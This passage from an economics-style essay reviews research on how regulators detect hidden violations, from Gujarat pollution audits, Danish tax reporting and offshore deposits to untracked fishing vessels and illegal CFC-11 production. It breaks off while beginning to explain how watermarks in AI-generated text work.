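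Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, and had put 73% in a narrow band just below it. The back-checks found 59% of the plants over the limit and only 19% in that band. An auditor who invents a reading has reason to put it just under the limit, because it clears the plant without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, the auditors' readings were 29 percentage points more likely than the back-checks to show compliance.

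Under the new system this gap shrank by 23 points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The new system also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured emissions at plants in both groups, including plants that had never submitted an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system than in the comparison group. For organic waste in water, measured by the oxygen that microbes need to break it down, a change of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The legal limit is 30, and the average reading was 191. Water pollution fell most, while the fall in air pollution was small enough to be chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group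 account for part of the average effect, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest readings.

The share of readings within the limit rose only from 57% to 60%, because almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. They improved most because only they faced a serious risk of punishment from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power more than 70% of the time when pollution was over ten times the limit, but rarely when a plant exceeded a limit by less than half.

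The new system did nothing about plants that submitted no audit, which made up between 26% and 36% of plants, depending on the year and the group. Some had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them, and others took the risk. Duflo and colleagues found signs that under the old system the plants that submitted no audit were especially dirty. They also warn that over a longer period the back-checkers might start colluding with the auditors, as the auditors had with the plants.

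### Pollution on days without a monitor

In Gujarat, auditors under both systems arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters during the visit and switch them off afterwards. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, examined whether pollution in American cities similarly falls on days when monitoring is expected. Many official monitors of airborne particles work only one day in six, to save on labour, and the EPA publishes the schedule beforehand. A county whose monitors record too much pollution faces stricter regulation.

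Zou used satellite measurements to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days. The air around these monitors was on average a little under 2% cleaner on the days they ran. Weekly patterns in traffic and work can't easily explain this, because on a six-day cycle the monitored day falls on a different day of the week each time. The difference was greatest when pollution was high and the area risked breaking the federal standard. Local governments also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that officials were helping to keep the readings down.

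The effect is small, but it occurred even though the instruments were accurate and nobody falsified a number. The readings were accurate for one day in six but made the other five look slightly better than they were. An authority can prevent this by measuring continuously or by keeping the schedule secret, as the Gujarat back-checkers did.

### Income that somebody else has already reported

Tax authorities often learn what a person earned from an employer or a bank, without sending an inspector. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) measured how much difference this makes in an experiment on more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. Danish employers report wages directly to the tax authority and banks report interest, but people declare other income themselves, such as earnings from self-employment.

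The authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of the taxpayers and did not audit the rest. The audits found that people had evaded tax on less than 1% of the income that third parties had reported, but on roughly 40% of the income that depended on the taxpayer's own report. Evasion was low overall only because third-party reports covered about 95% of income.

Age, sex and other personal traits explained little of the evasion once Kleven and colleagues took account of who had reported the income, which suggests that employees don't evade less just because they are more honest than the self-employed. The next year, the authority sent randomly chosen taxpayers a letter warning them of an audit that was either certain or 50% likely. People who received a letter declared more self-reported income, especially if the audit was certain. The letters had no effect on income that third parties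 reported, since there was hardly any evasion left to prevent. An audit the year before had the same pattern of effects.

The difference is in p, Kaplow and Shavell's probability of detection. A plumber who hides a cash payment will probably get away with it, so the expected penalty is small. A nurse whose hospital has reported her salary knows that a computer will compare the hospital's figure with hers, so p is close to 1 and the expected penalty for a false return is nearly the full fine. The tax authority doesn't need to raise the fine or offer her a reduced penalty for self-reporting.

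### When the third party joins in

The hospital has little reason to lie for the nurse. A business deducts wages from its taxable profit, so understating them may increase its own tax, and a bank gains little by hiding a customer's interest. But sometimes both sides gain from hiding income. A restaurant that pays its cook in cash can avoid payroll taxes while the cook avoids income tax, so neither will tell the tax authority. These wages are never counted as third-party-reported income, which is partly why evasion in that category looks so low.

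Collusion becomes harder as more people have to keep the secret. In *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (2016), Kleven, Kreiner and Saez analyse a firm in which any employee might expose the fraud after a quarrel, out of conscience or by mistake. If each employee has a 1% chance of doing so each year, independently of the others, the chance that ten employees all keep the secret for a year is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. For 500 employees, it is less than 1%. The effect depends on written records that many employees can see, so a large firm can still hide a payment that only its owner and accountant know about.

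A government can also give the third party a reason to want an accurate report. Mexican employers used to understate wages to the social security agency, and many workers had little reason to object because their pensions hardly depended on the reported figure. A 1997 reform tied younger workers' pensions more closely to their reported wages. Kumler, Verhoogen and Frías found that employers then understated wages less for the age groups with more at stake.

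Under the old system in Gujarat, nominally third-party auditors depended on the plants for their income, and only the auditor and the plant had to stay quiet to hide a violation. The audit reports became useful when plants could no longer choose their auditors and an independent college might repeat the readings. So self-reports are reliable when the authority has a real chance of learning the same facts from someone who gains nothing by hiding them, at a time the reporting party cannot predict. Reduced penalties can then make enforcement cheaper, but few violators will confess without that risk of discovery.

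## Companies and bank deposits that moved beyond disclosure rules

Danish taxpayers hid almost none of the income that their banks reported, but a saver can move money to a foreign bank that reports nothing to Denmark. A company that doesn't want to publish accounts can likewise trade its shares in a market that doesn't require them. Economists have measured both kinds of move and found that companies that moved lost value, while depositors could move at little cost.

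### A filing rule for one marketplace

Shares in many small American companies trade over the counter, through dealers who quote prices, rather than on a stock exchange. In the 1990s dealers posted many of these quotes on the OTC Bulletin Board, an electronic service of the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the industry's own regulator. Companies could appear there without filing accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator. The law generally required accounts from over-the-counter companies only if they had more than $10 million in assets and more than 500 holders of record, the owners listed in the company's books. Because brokers usually hold customers' shares in their own names, a company could have thousands of investors but fewer than 500 holders of record.

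In 1999 NASD adopted an "eligibility rule" that required companies on the Bulletin Board to file regular reports with the SEC. Starting that summer, it removed companies in batches if they didn't comply. Their shares could still trade on the Pink Sheets, a private quotation service that required no filings.

*Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation* (Bushee and Leuz, 2005) examined the companies that left, those that began to file and those that had been filing all along. A large fraction left, mostly small companies for which filing was expensive. Leaving was associated with a loss of 6% to 25% of market value. Shares in the companies that began to file became more liquid, meaning easier to buy and sell without moving the price. The companies that had already been filing had to do nothing new, yet their share prices rose and their shares became permanently more liquid.

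The companies that left may have been doing badly for other reasons, so the rule may not have caused their whole loss. Investors may also have taken a company's departure as a sign that the accounts they hadn't seen were bad, much as the used-car buyers did with silent sellers. In that case the rule did cause the loss, but through investors' suspicions as well as the inconvenience of the Pink Sheets.

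That inconvenience can be considerable. *Down and Out in the Stock Market* followed companies that the New York Stock Exchange removed in 2002 and whose shares then traded on the Pink Sheets. The spread, the gap between dealers' selling and buying prices, tripled as a percentage of the share price. If the spread on a $1 share had been two cents, an investor who bought and immediately sold would now lose six cents a share instead of two. The shares also became twice as volatile. However, many of these companies were in trouble, and they had come from a much more demanding market than the Bulletin Board.

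### Why companies that already filed gained

The existing filers' gain is surprising because their accounts were already public. A likely explanation is that many investors did not check which companies filed.

Suppose the Bulletin Board has 100 companies. Sixty file accounts, and their shares are worth $10 each. Of the 40 that don't file, 20 have shares worth $10 and 20 have shares worth $4. Investors who don't check pay the average, $8.80, for any of them. Under the new rule, ten of the good non-filers begin to file. The other 30 leave, either because they have something to hide or because filing would cost too much. The 70 remaining companies all have shares worth $10, so investors can pay that without checking. The existing filers' share price rises by almost 14% even though they published nothing new.

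Shares in the 30 companies that left are worth $6 on average, so shares in the ten good ones fall from $8.80 to $6, although their businesses haven't changed. Those ten might still have been right to leave. If one of them has 100,000 shares, filing would raise its market value by $400,000, but audits and lawyers costing $100,000 a year would cancel that gain in four years.

In this example the rule helps existing filers even though other companies escape it, because the non-filers leave the Bulletin Board and investors can see where a company trades. If the companies that left could still have appeared there, investors would have kept paying the average price.

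There are other possible explanations. When a company starts to publish accounts, investors can also use them to value its competitors. The removals also left investors who wanted Bulletin Board shares with fewer to choose from, which could have raised the prices of those that remained. That price rise would be a transfer from the companies that left rather than a benefit of better information.

*The Twilight Zone* (2017) examined these markets over a longer period, from 2001 to 2010, and covered more than 10,000 companies, according to Chicago Booth's *On OTC Markets, Lowering the Bar for Regulation Lowers Market Quality*. Shares on the Pink Sheets were less liquid than those on the Bulletin Board and more likely to lose nearly all their value. Both problems were worse still on the Grey Market, where disclosure requirements are weakest.

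Weak companies tend to end up in lax markets, so a simple comparison of markets would exaggerate the effect of disclosure. *The Twilight Zone* therefore also examined companies that changed market or filing status, and again found a link between market quality and regulation. This approach reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because a company that stops filing has often had bad news as well.

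### A law that applied in every market

A company could escape the 1999 rule by changing markets because the rule applied only to the Bulletin Board. An earlier law applied to companies themselves. Companies on the stock exchanges had been required to publish accounts since 1934, and in 1964 Congress extended the duty to over-the-counter companies above a certain size. These over-the-counter companies had to register with the SEC, file regular audited accounts, send shareholders detailed information before votes, and report insiders' shareholdings and trades. A company could escape these duties only by falling below the limits on assets or number of shareholders, not by moving to another dealer or quotation service.

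In *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (2006), Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen estimated how much shareholders valued the change. No electronic price data existed for these companies, so they assembled records for 1,196 of them from printed issues of *Barron's* and eleven other publications. A company's shares returned about 3.5% more than expected in the weeks around the announcement that it had begun to comply.

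By then investors had known about the law for some time and had probably guessed which companies would comply, so the 3.5% measures only part of the law's effect. To measure the whole effect, Greenstone and colleagues examined returns from January 1963, before the law was proposed, to November 1965, when investors knew which companies had registered. They compared the over-the-counter companies that had to begin all four kinds of disclosure with similar exchange-listed companies, which the law did not affect. The newly covered companies returned 11.5% to 22.1% more, a gain of $3.2 billion to $6.2 billion in 2005 dollars for the companies in the sample.

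These larger figures depend on statistical adjustments for the overall market and for the kinds of shares involved. Without those adjustments, the newly covered companies still did better than the exchange companies, but the difference could have been due to chance. Two other results make the finding more believable. The companies that had to begin all four kinds of disclosure did better than those that already filed accounts and had to begin only the last two. The advantage also disappeared the following year, when investors learned almost nothing new about the law.

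A higher share price doesn't prove that the law made society richer. Suppose a manager spends $5 million of a company's money on a lavish office that is worth only $2 million to him. If disclosure forces him to stop, shareholders gain $5 million, he loses $2 million, and the net gain is $3 million. If he had been paying himself the $5 million instead, his loss would equal the shareholders' gain, and the net gain would be zero. Greenstone and colleagues could not tell how much of the shareholders' gain was a transfer from insiders.

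Company size may explain why the 1964 law looks better for the companies it newly covered than the 1999 rule does. In 2005 dollars, the companies that had to begin all four kinds of disclosure in 1964 had an average market value of about $280 million, though half were worth less than $57 million. The companies in Bushee and Leuz's sample averaged about $9 million. A filing cost of $200,000 a year would be 0.07% of a $280 million company's value but 2.2% of a $9 million company's. Filing also soon became more expensive. *Will More Sunlight Fade the Pink Sheets?* (2006) notes that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which imposed stricter accounting controls on companies that file with the SEC, came shortly after the eligibility rule.

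### When the Pink Sheets route closed

In September 2020 the SEC adopted a rule barring dealers from publicly quoting an over-the-counter share unless current information about the company was available. Companies had until September 28, 2021 to publish this information. After that, if a company had not done so, dealers could quote its shares only on an "Expert Market" that the public cannot see.

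Bartlett and Honigsberg, in *When Disclosure Pays*, followed more than 3,000 securities whose issuers were not publishing current information when the SEC announced the change. About 800 issuers began publishing it in time. The rest, nearly three-quarters, lost their public quotes. The average number of dealers quoting prices for their shares fell from nearly six to fewer than three, and the proportion of these securities with quotes for both buying and selling fell from about 90% to less than 15%.

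When a company first signalled that it would comply, its share price rose by an average of 19.5% over three days relative to the market. Prices rose even for companies that reported no revenue. This suggests that investors valued continued access to the public market as well as the information, so the 19.5% overstates the value of the accounts alone.

Most companies therefore chose not to disclose, even when it meant losing nearly all public trading in their shares. For some, disclosure probably cost more than the lost trading. But Bartlett and Honigsberg point out that insiders make the decision, while outside shareholders bear much of the loss. A director who never plans to sell may not care that the shares are hard to trade, and one who has been misusing company money has a strong reason to keep the accounts private.

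### Bank information on request

Until 2009 most tax havens refused to share bank information with foreign tax authorities. In April of that year the G20, a group of large economies, threatened them with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties to exchange information. Havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year, and the G20 declared that the era of bank secrecy was over. Almost a third of the 2009 treaties were between one haven and another. These treaties counted toward the 12 but did not help the countries that were losing tax revenue.

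The treaties also limited what governments could ask. France could ask Switzerland about a particular taxpayer if it already had good evidence against that person, but it could not ask for a list of French customers. Johannesen and Zucman (2014) note in *The End of Bank Secrecy?* that the United States made only 894 requests under all its treaties between 2006 and 2010. A single Swiss bank admitted having more than 19,000 American customers with undeclared accounts. Even if every request had concerned a different customer of that bank, the requests would have covered fewer than 5% of them.

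Some customers moved their deposits anyway. After France and Switzerland agreed in August 2009 to exchange information, someone secretly recorded one of France's richest people and her wealth manager discussing two undeclared Swiss accounts worth $160 million. The manager thought it too risky to leave the money in Switzerland or bring it home, and suggested Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to share information with France. The money went back to France only after newspapers reported on the tapes.

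To see how common such moves were, Johannesen and Zucman obtained confidential figures from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, on how much the residents of each country had deposited in each of 13 havens every quarter from the end of 2003 to mid-2011. A treaty between a country and a haven reduced that country's deposits in the haven by about 11%. Some of these deposits belong to companies with no tax to evade. If tax evaders own half, the treaty reduced their deposits by about 22%.

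Total deposits in havens, however, stayed at about $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011. The money moved to havens with fewer treaties. Deposits fell by 15% in Guernsey, which signed 19 treaties that met the international standard, and rose by 60% in Cyprus, which signed two. Each additional treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2% in every haven with which it had no treaty. The havens that gained were those that had also stayed out of an EU scheme for taxing interest Europeans earned abroad.

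The decline in deposits under treaties is better established than the shift to other havens. Deposits that banks held with one another, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, did not fall after a treaty, so it is unlikely that business in the treaty havens was slowing for some other reason. But when Johannesen and Zucman controlled for anything that might have affected a particular haven in a particular year, they still found a modest decline but could no longer detect the shift. The constant total of haven deposits is important evidence for the shift because it doesn't depend on that calculation.

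Swiss figures give little sign that depositors left their money where it was and started to declare it. In 2011 French residents declared only about 10% of the interest they earned in Switzerland, and declarations rose no faster among residents of countries with a new treaty than among other Europeans.

### How displacement hides in the figures

Suppose people hold 100 units of hidden deposits abroad, 60 in countries that agree to exchange information and 40 in countries that do not. If the agreement leads owners to withdraw 20 of the 60, deposits in the joining countries fall by a third, wherever the 20 units go. Total hidden deposits fall only by the amount that owners bring home and declare.

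| Share of the withdrawn money that moves to other havens | Deposits in joining countries | Deposits in other countries | Total | Fall in joining countries | Fall overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 | 80 | 33% | 20% |
| 50% | 40 | 50 | 90 | 33% | 10% |
| 75% | 40 | 55 | 95 | 33% | 5% |
| All | 40 | 60 | 100 | 33% | none |

Let c be the initial share of deposits held in joining countries, f the fraction of those deposits that owners withdraw, and d the share of withdrawals that moves to other havens. Total deposits then fall by c × f × (1 − d). If c is 60%, f is one third and d is 75%, the fall is 0.6 × ⅓ × 0.25, or 5%.

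Displacement can also exaggerate a rule's measured effect, as it may have done with the exempt power plants in the American greenhouse gas programme. When 75% of the withdrawn money moves to the other countries, deposits there rise from 40 to 55. Deposits in the joining countries fall by a third, but measured relative to the other countries they fall by just over half. Johannesen and Zucman partly address this by separately estimating how much money moved to havens without a treaty.

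Their figures are closest to the bottom row, with most of the withdrawn money going to other havens. Total deposits also change for unrelated reasons, such as interest rates and economic growth, so a constant total doesn't prove that d was exactly 100%.

### Automatic reports and the country that stayed out

Governments responded by making reports automatic and extending them to many more countries at once. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published the Common Reporting Standard in 2014. Banks in participating countries identify customers who live abroad and report their balances, interest, dividends and proceeds from sales to the local tax authority. Every year, that authority sends the information to the country where the customer lives, without waiting for a request. If an account belongs to a company, the bank often has to find out who ultimately owns the company. The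 first exchanges began in September 2017, and most well-known tax havens joined.

The United States did not. Its own law, passed in 2010, already required foreign banks to report on American customers. In return, the United States sends other countries much less information, such as the interest on some individuals' bank accounts, and it doesn't identify the people behind companies that hold accounts. It also exempts foreigners from tax on some investment income.

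Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard*, found that the new standard reduced foreign deposits in tax havens by 11.5%. An earlier version of the study estimated a fall of 11.9%, or about $46 billion. Using data from late 2014 to September 2017, it compared deposits that residents of 41 EU and OECD countries held in six havens, including Switzerland, Luxembourg and Hong Kong, with deposits in non-haven countries. It found that the fall began when each haven passed its law implementing the standard, before any tax authority had received a report.

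Over roughly the same period, deposits in the United States rose by 10.9%, or about $60 billion, relative to deposits in other countries that are not havens. Some of this money probably came from the havens, but the data include only totals, so individual deposits can't be traced between countries. The rise was larger than the fall in the six havens, so at least some must have come from elsewhere. The comparison also depends on a single country, so the estimate would include the effect of anything else that attracted foreign deposits to the United States at the time. Casi and colleagues tested for several such causes, including economic growth, and still caution against crediting the whole increase to the standard.

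If the $60 billion did come from tax evaders, the United States played the same role in 2016 that Hong Kong had in 2009. But there were fewer other places to go, and most of the remaining countries outside the standard lacked a large, stable financial system. Tax evaders could still move their money out of banks, for example by buying property, or use types of institution that the standard exempts.

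### How much wealth is still hidden

Recent estimates show that people keep about as much wealth offshore as before, but hide much less of it. Faye, Godar and colleagues (2025), in *Global Offshore Wealth, 2001-2023*, estimate that households held about $13 trillion in foreign financial centres in 2023. The total has stayed near 10% of world GDP since 2001. Switzerland managed almost half of this wealth before the 2008 financial crisis and 22% in 2023. Over about two decades, the share in Asian centres rose from 19% to 37% and the American share from 2% to 10%. Economic growth in Asia explains some of this shift, so not all of it comes from people avoiding disclosure.

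In 2007 and 2008, owners failed to report roughly 90% to 95% of offshore wealth to their tax authorities. Untaxed offshore wealth equalled about 9% of world GDP until 2015 and has since fallen to 3% to 4%, according to EUobserver, citing the EU Tax Observatory, a research centre. Most of the drop came soon after automatic exchange began, and progress has slowed since 2018. Oxfam (2026) puts untaxed offshore wealth at $3.55 trillion in 2024, and Oxfam's *Untaxed wealth hidden offshore by richest 0.1%* gives a range of 2% to 4% of GDP.

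These figures for untaxed wealth are less certain than those for the total, because researchers have to assume how much of the total owners declare. Oxfam's estimate builds on scenarios from the EU Tax Observatory. The best direct evidence comes from Denmark, where researchers used reports the tax authority receives from abroad. According to Faye and colleagues, those researchers found that only 17% of Danish residents' foreign financial wealth is still hidden. Denmark has an unusually capable tax authority, so other countries have probably uncovered less.

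The 100-unit example shows how hidden wealth can fall so far while offshore wealth hardly changes. If 15 units move to other havens, 5 go home and 40 stay in the joining countries, offshore deposits fall only from 100 to 95. Deposit figures alone would not show how much of that 95 is still hidden. Nearly all of it is if the joining countries answer only specific requests, but if their banks report automatically, only the 55 units in other countries stay hidden.

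According to Oxfam, 126 countries and territories had signed up to the standard by March 2025, but many poorer countries had not, so their tax authorities don't receive the reports. *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency* (Godar and Vergara, 2026) finds that upper-middle-income countries own a growing share of offshore wealth.

### What it cost to leave

A company that left the Bulletin Board could not take with it the investors who were willing to buy its shares there. Investors could see that it had left, and they paid less for its shares on the Pink Sheets. The rule therefore helped the companies that stayed, even though many others escaped it. It did less to make companies disclose, because filing was more expensive than leaving for many small companies, and the insiders who chose to leave did not bear the whole cost.

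A depositor does not need to find buyers, since a dollar is worth the same in Hong Kong as in Zurich. A bank can transfer it in a day without the tax authority at home finding out. In 2009 moving a deposit cost little more than the bank's fees, and the 12-treaty threshold left many havens open. Leaving became harder when most of the large financial centres agreed, at about the same time, to report automatically. A disclosure rule can therefore work despite some departures if those who leave lose customers or investors who can see that they have left. Otherwise, the rule has to cover nearly every place they could go.

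## Fishing vessels and banned gases found without their owners' reports

Trawlers and chemical plants are harder to hide than bank deposits because ships reflect radar and escaped gas spreads through the atmosphere. Outsiders can measure these traces and subtract the activity that operators have reported. The remainder may include rule-breaking, measurement error, and activity that nobody had to report. Researchers have used this method to study fishing fleets and the banned gas CFC-11.

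### What a ship's transponder broadcasts

The Automatic Identification System (AIS) is a radio transponder that helps ships avoid collisions. It regularly broadcasts a ship's identity, position, speed and course to any receiver in range, including satellites. Because the signals are public, researchers can track individual fishing vessels and infer from their movements when they are fishing.

Many vessels don't have to carry AIS. The rules vary with a vessel's size, activity, flag and location, and some vessels that carry AIS may lawfully turn it off. Crews can switch off the transponder or make it broadcast a false position. Many fishing vessels carry a separate vessel monitoring system, which reports to their flag state's government and which crews may not legally disable. Governments rarely share this data, so it seldom helps a coast guard watching a foreign fleet.

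### Vessels that switched off

A gap in a vessel's signal doesn't prove that the crew switched off the transponder, because satellite coverage is patchy and signals interfere with each other in crowded waters. *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* attributes only 11% to 16% of the hidden fishing activity there to crews deliberately switching off transponders, and most of the rest to technical problems.

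Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, therefore counted only gaps that were hard to explain except as deliberate. Using signals from 2017 to 2019, they kept gaps of at least 12 hours that began more than 50 nautical miles from shore, in areas with good satellite reception. They also required that satellites had received at least 14 positions from the vessel in the 12 hours before the gap. They tested these criteria on gaps they had already classified using another company's satellite data, and 86% of the gaps that met the criteria were deliberate.

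They found 55,368 suspected switch-offs, involving more than 40% of the fishing vessels in these waters. The switch-offs hid between 3.2% and 6.0% of the vessels' time at sea. The lower figure includes at most two weeks of any one gap, since a very long silence may have another cause. The range was 6.5% to 13.8% for Spanish vessels, 4.7% to 8.3% for American vessels, and 3.0% to 5.4% for Chinese vessels.

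Some of these vessels were probably breaking the law. Switch-offs were common where refrigerated cargo ships wait to collect catches at sea, a practice that can be used to mix illegal fish with legal fish. They were also common near the edges of other countries' exclusive economic zones, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from the coast where a country controls fishing. The *Oyang 77* switched off nine times beside Argentina's zone before the country's coast guard caught it and accused it of fishing illegally inside the zone.

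Other crews had lawful reasons for switching off AIS. American trawlers near Alaska often did so although their government could still track them through the other system, so they were probably hiding good fishing grounds from competitors. Tuna vessels off West Africa and in the Arabian Sea seem to have been hiding from pirates. A coast guard that assumed every vessel with its AIS off was poaching would often be wrong.

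### Vessels that never broadcast

Welch and colleagues could detect a vessel only if it had been broadcasting before it went silent. Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues looked for the others in images from European radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud (*Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, 2024). The images, from 2017 to 2021, covered coastal waters that make up about 15% of the ocean but contain more than three-quarters of industrial activity at sea.

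A ship appears in a radar image as a spot brighter than the sea around it. Software picked out these spots, and a neural network discarded false ones and estimated each ship's length. Another network used the ship's length and surroundings, such as the water depth and distance from port, to classify it as a fishing or non-fishing vessel. Paolo and colleagues then used AIS positions from before and after each image to estimate where each broadcasting ship was when the satellite passed. They matched a spot to a broadcasting ship if the ship's estimated position was nearby and its length was about right. They classified unmatched ships as "not publicly tracked".

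Between 72% and 76% of industrial fishing vessels were not publicly tracked, compared with 21% to 30% of other ships. The ranges reflect uncertainty about which untracked ships were fishing. The radar missed most vessels under 15 metres long, which are less likely to carry AIS, so the untracked share of all fishing vessels is probably higher.

Switching off AIS probably explains little of this. Suppose radar finds 100 industrial fishing vessels near a coast and 26 of them match an AIS signal. If vessels with AIS hide 6% of their time, which is Welch and colleagues' upper figure for offshore waters, the 26 matched vessels come from a group of about 28, and switching off accounts for only about two of the 74 unmatched vessels. The rate may be higher near shore, and some of the other 72 may be illegally keeping their transponders off all the time. But many have no duty to broadcast, and others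 broadcast where satellite reception is poor or where governments restrict the data that shore stations collect.

On the open ocean, the untracked share is usually smaller but varies widely. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* (Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues, 2022) examines vessels that fish with long lines of baited hooks. Those without an AIS signal accounted for about 35% of this fishing north of Madagascar, but only 10% near French Polynesia and Kiribati's Line Islands.

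AIS data showed similar amounts of industrial fishing in Europe and Asia, but Paolo and colleagues found 70% of the fishing vessels in Asia. From 2017 to 2019, the world's highest density of fishing vessels was off the western side of the Korean Peninsula, where most vessels did not broadcast. Fishing activity there peaked every May, when China closes its own waters to fishing, so the boats had probably moved there from China. The activity fell by 85% when North Korea shut its borders during the COVID-19 pandemic.

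A radar image shows a vessel's position and approximate length but not its name, owner or flag. The two satellites together passed over most coasts only about once every six days. A poacher could also be far away before a patrol boat arrived, so the images are more useful for deciding where to patrol than for prosecuting a particular crew.

### CFC-11 that no country had reported

CFC-11 is one of the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers used it mainly to make insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, countries agreed to end almost all CFC production by 2010 and to report any remaining production to a United Nations secretariat. Reported production of CFC-11 had been close to zero since 2006, but old foam and equipment still held about 1.4 million tonnes in 2008. This stock, known as the bank, leaks slowly, and scientists expected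 emissions to fall as it emptied.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that emissions of the gas had risen instead. Its concentration, measured at remote sites around the world, fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year from 2015 to 2017.

Scientists can calculate emissions from this slowdown because the atmosphere destroys CFC-11 at a fairly steady rate. In the mid-2010s, the atmosphere held roughly 5.3 million tonnes. The gas lasts about 57.5 years on average, so about 92,000 tonnes disappeared each year. The total would shrink by 38,000 tonnes a year if emissions were 54,000 tonnes, but by only 25,000 if they were 67,000.

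Those two emission figures are Montzka and colleagues' estimates for 2002 to 2012 and for 2014 to 2016, each with an uncertainty of 3,000 tonnes. The researchers put the rise at 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000. Changes in the winds that carry the gas to the upper atmosphere, where sunlight destroys it, could also have slowed the decline. Based on computer models of these winds, the true rise might have been as little as half the estimate. But winds alone could not explain why the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%. This growth pointed to new emissions in the north, which take time to spread south.

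The extra gas might still have come from the bank rather than from new production. *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions* notes that nobody knows exactly how fast old equipment leaks. A bank of 1.2 million tonnes emits 48,000 tonnes a year if it leaks at 4% and 60,000 if it leaks at 5%. That difference of 12,000 tonnes is almost as large as the rise Montzka and colleagues found.

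Changes over time let them rule out this explanation more confidently. A shrinking bank that leaks at a constant rate emits less every year, so for the bank to account for all the emissions, its leak rate would have had to double in 15 years. Demolishing old buildings might release more gas, but that increase should have come first in the rich countries that used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, and American emissions fell between 2008 and 2014. Montzka and colleagues concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

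### How the source was narrowed down

Air samples from Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, pointed to eastern Asia as a possible source of the CFC-11. After 2012, autumn samples with more CFC-11 also tended to contain more of other industrial gases that come largely from that region. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, studied the region using measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. When the wind blows from a source towards a station, the concentration there rises for a few hours or days. A computer model can estimate where the gas came from by combining many of these rises with weather records.

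Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* reports that CFC emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than before, mainly in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. That increase was at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. The two stations detect little from more distant regions, so their data could not show where the rest came from.

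After the 2018 study appeared, investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, went to China and found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 by foam manufacturers, according to the agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. Inside Climate News reports in *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise of a Climate Super-Pollutant* that the scientific studies and these investigations led the Chinese government to crack down on production.

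### What happened after the crackdown

Global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes (26%) between 2018 and 2019, with an uncertainty of about 6,000 tonnes, according to NOAA (2021), the American agency where Montzka works. That brought them to about 52,000 tonnes a year, near their level before the rise. Emissions from eastern China were 5,000 tonnes in 2019, about 10,000 (±3,000) tonnes below their average for 2014 to 2017.

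The crackdown may not explain the whole fall in emissions. Factories that make CFC-11 also release some carbon tetrachloride, a raw material, and CFC-12, a by-product. Emissions of both from eastern China started to fall one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did, so some producers may have stopped before Montzka and colleagues published their results in May 2018. The CFC-11 that manufacturers had already put into foam will also leak for years. By 2019, the recent production may have added as much as 112,000 tonnes to the CFC-11 stored in eastern China.

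Scientists still compare countries' reports with atmospheric measurements, but a mismatch doesn't always show a violation. The treaty lets factories make CFCs as feedstocks (raw materials for other chemicals), and some of this gas escapes. Better detection of illegal production would not prevent these permitted emissions. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product and feedstock production* points to an increase that countries' reports don't show. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that rising feedstock emissions, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

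### When subtraction can find a defector

Unreported CFC-11 was easier to identify because reported production was almost zero. If countries had reported making 300,000 tonnes a year, and those reports could be wrong by 10%, or 30,000 tonnes, in either direction, an extra 13,000 tonnes would have been well within the margin of error. The fishing studies have a similar problem, because so many vessels may legally stay off AIS that an unmatched vessel is only weak evidence of an offence.

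Evidence of a violation also has to reach someone with the power to act. The Chinese government could inspect factories in Shandong and shut them down. Argentina's coast guard can seize a vessel that it catches poaching in Argentine waters, but on the high seas it generally has to leave enforcement to the flag state, which may not want to act.

An authority can therefore find people who refuse to report if their activity leaves a physical trace they can't suppress and the authority knows how much lawful activity to subtract. Finding them changes their conduct only if the trace leads to a place where some authority is able and willing to enforce the rule.

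## Watermarks in models whose weights anyone can download

AI-generated text carries no unavoidable trace, unlike illegal CFC-11 production, which released gas that monitoring stations could detect. A developer who wants others to recognise the text therefore has to add a trace, such as a watermark that makes some word choices slightly more common than they would be by chance. Whether users can avoid the watermark depends on which part of the software adds it.

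### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but it is simplest to imagine whole words. The model scores every word in its vocabulary. A separate step, called sampling, converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw the next word at random. After "The road was long and", for example, "winding" and "narrow" might each have a 50% chance.

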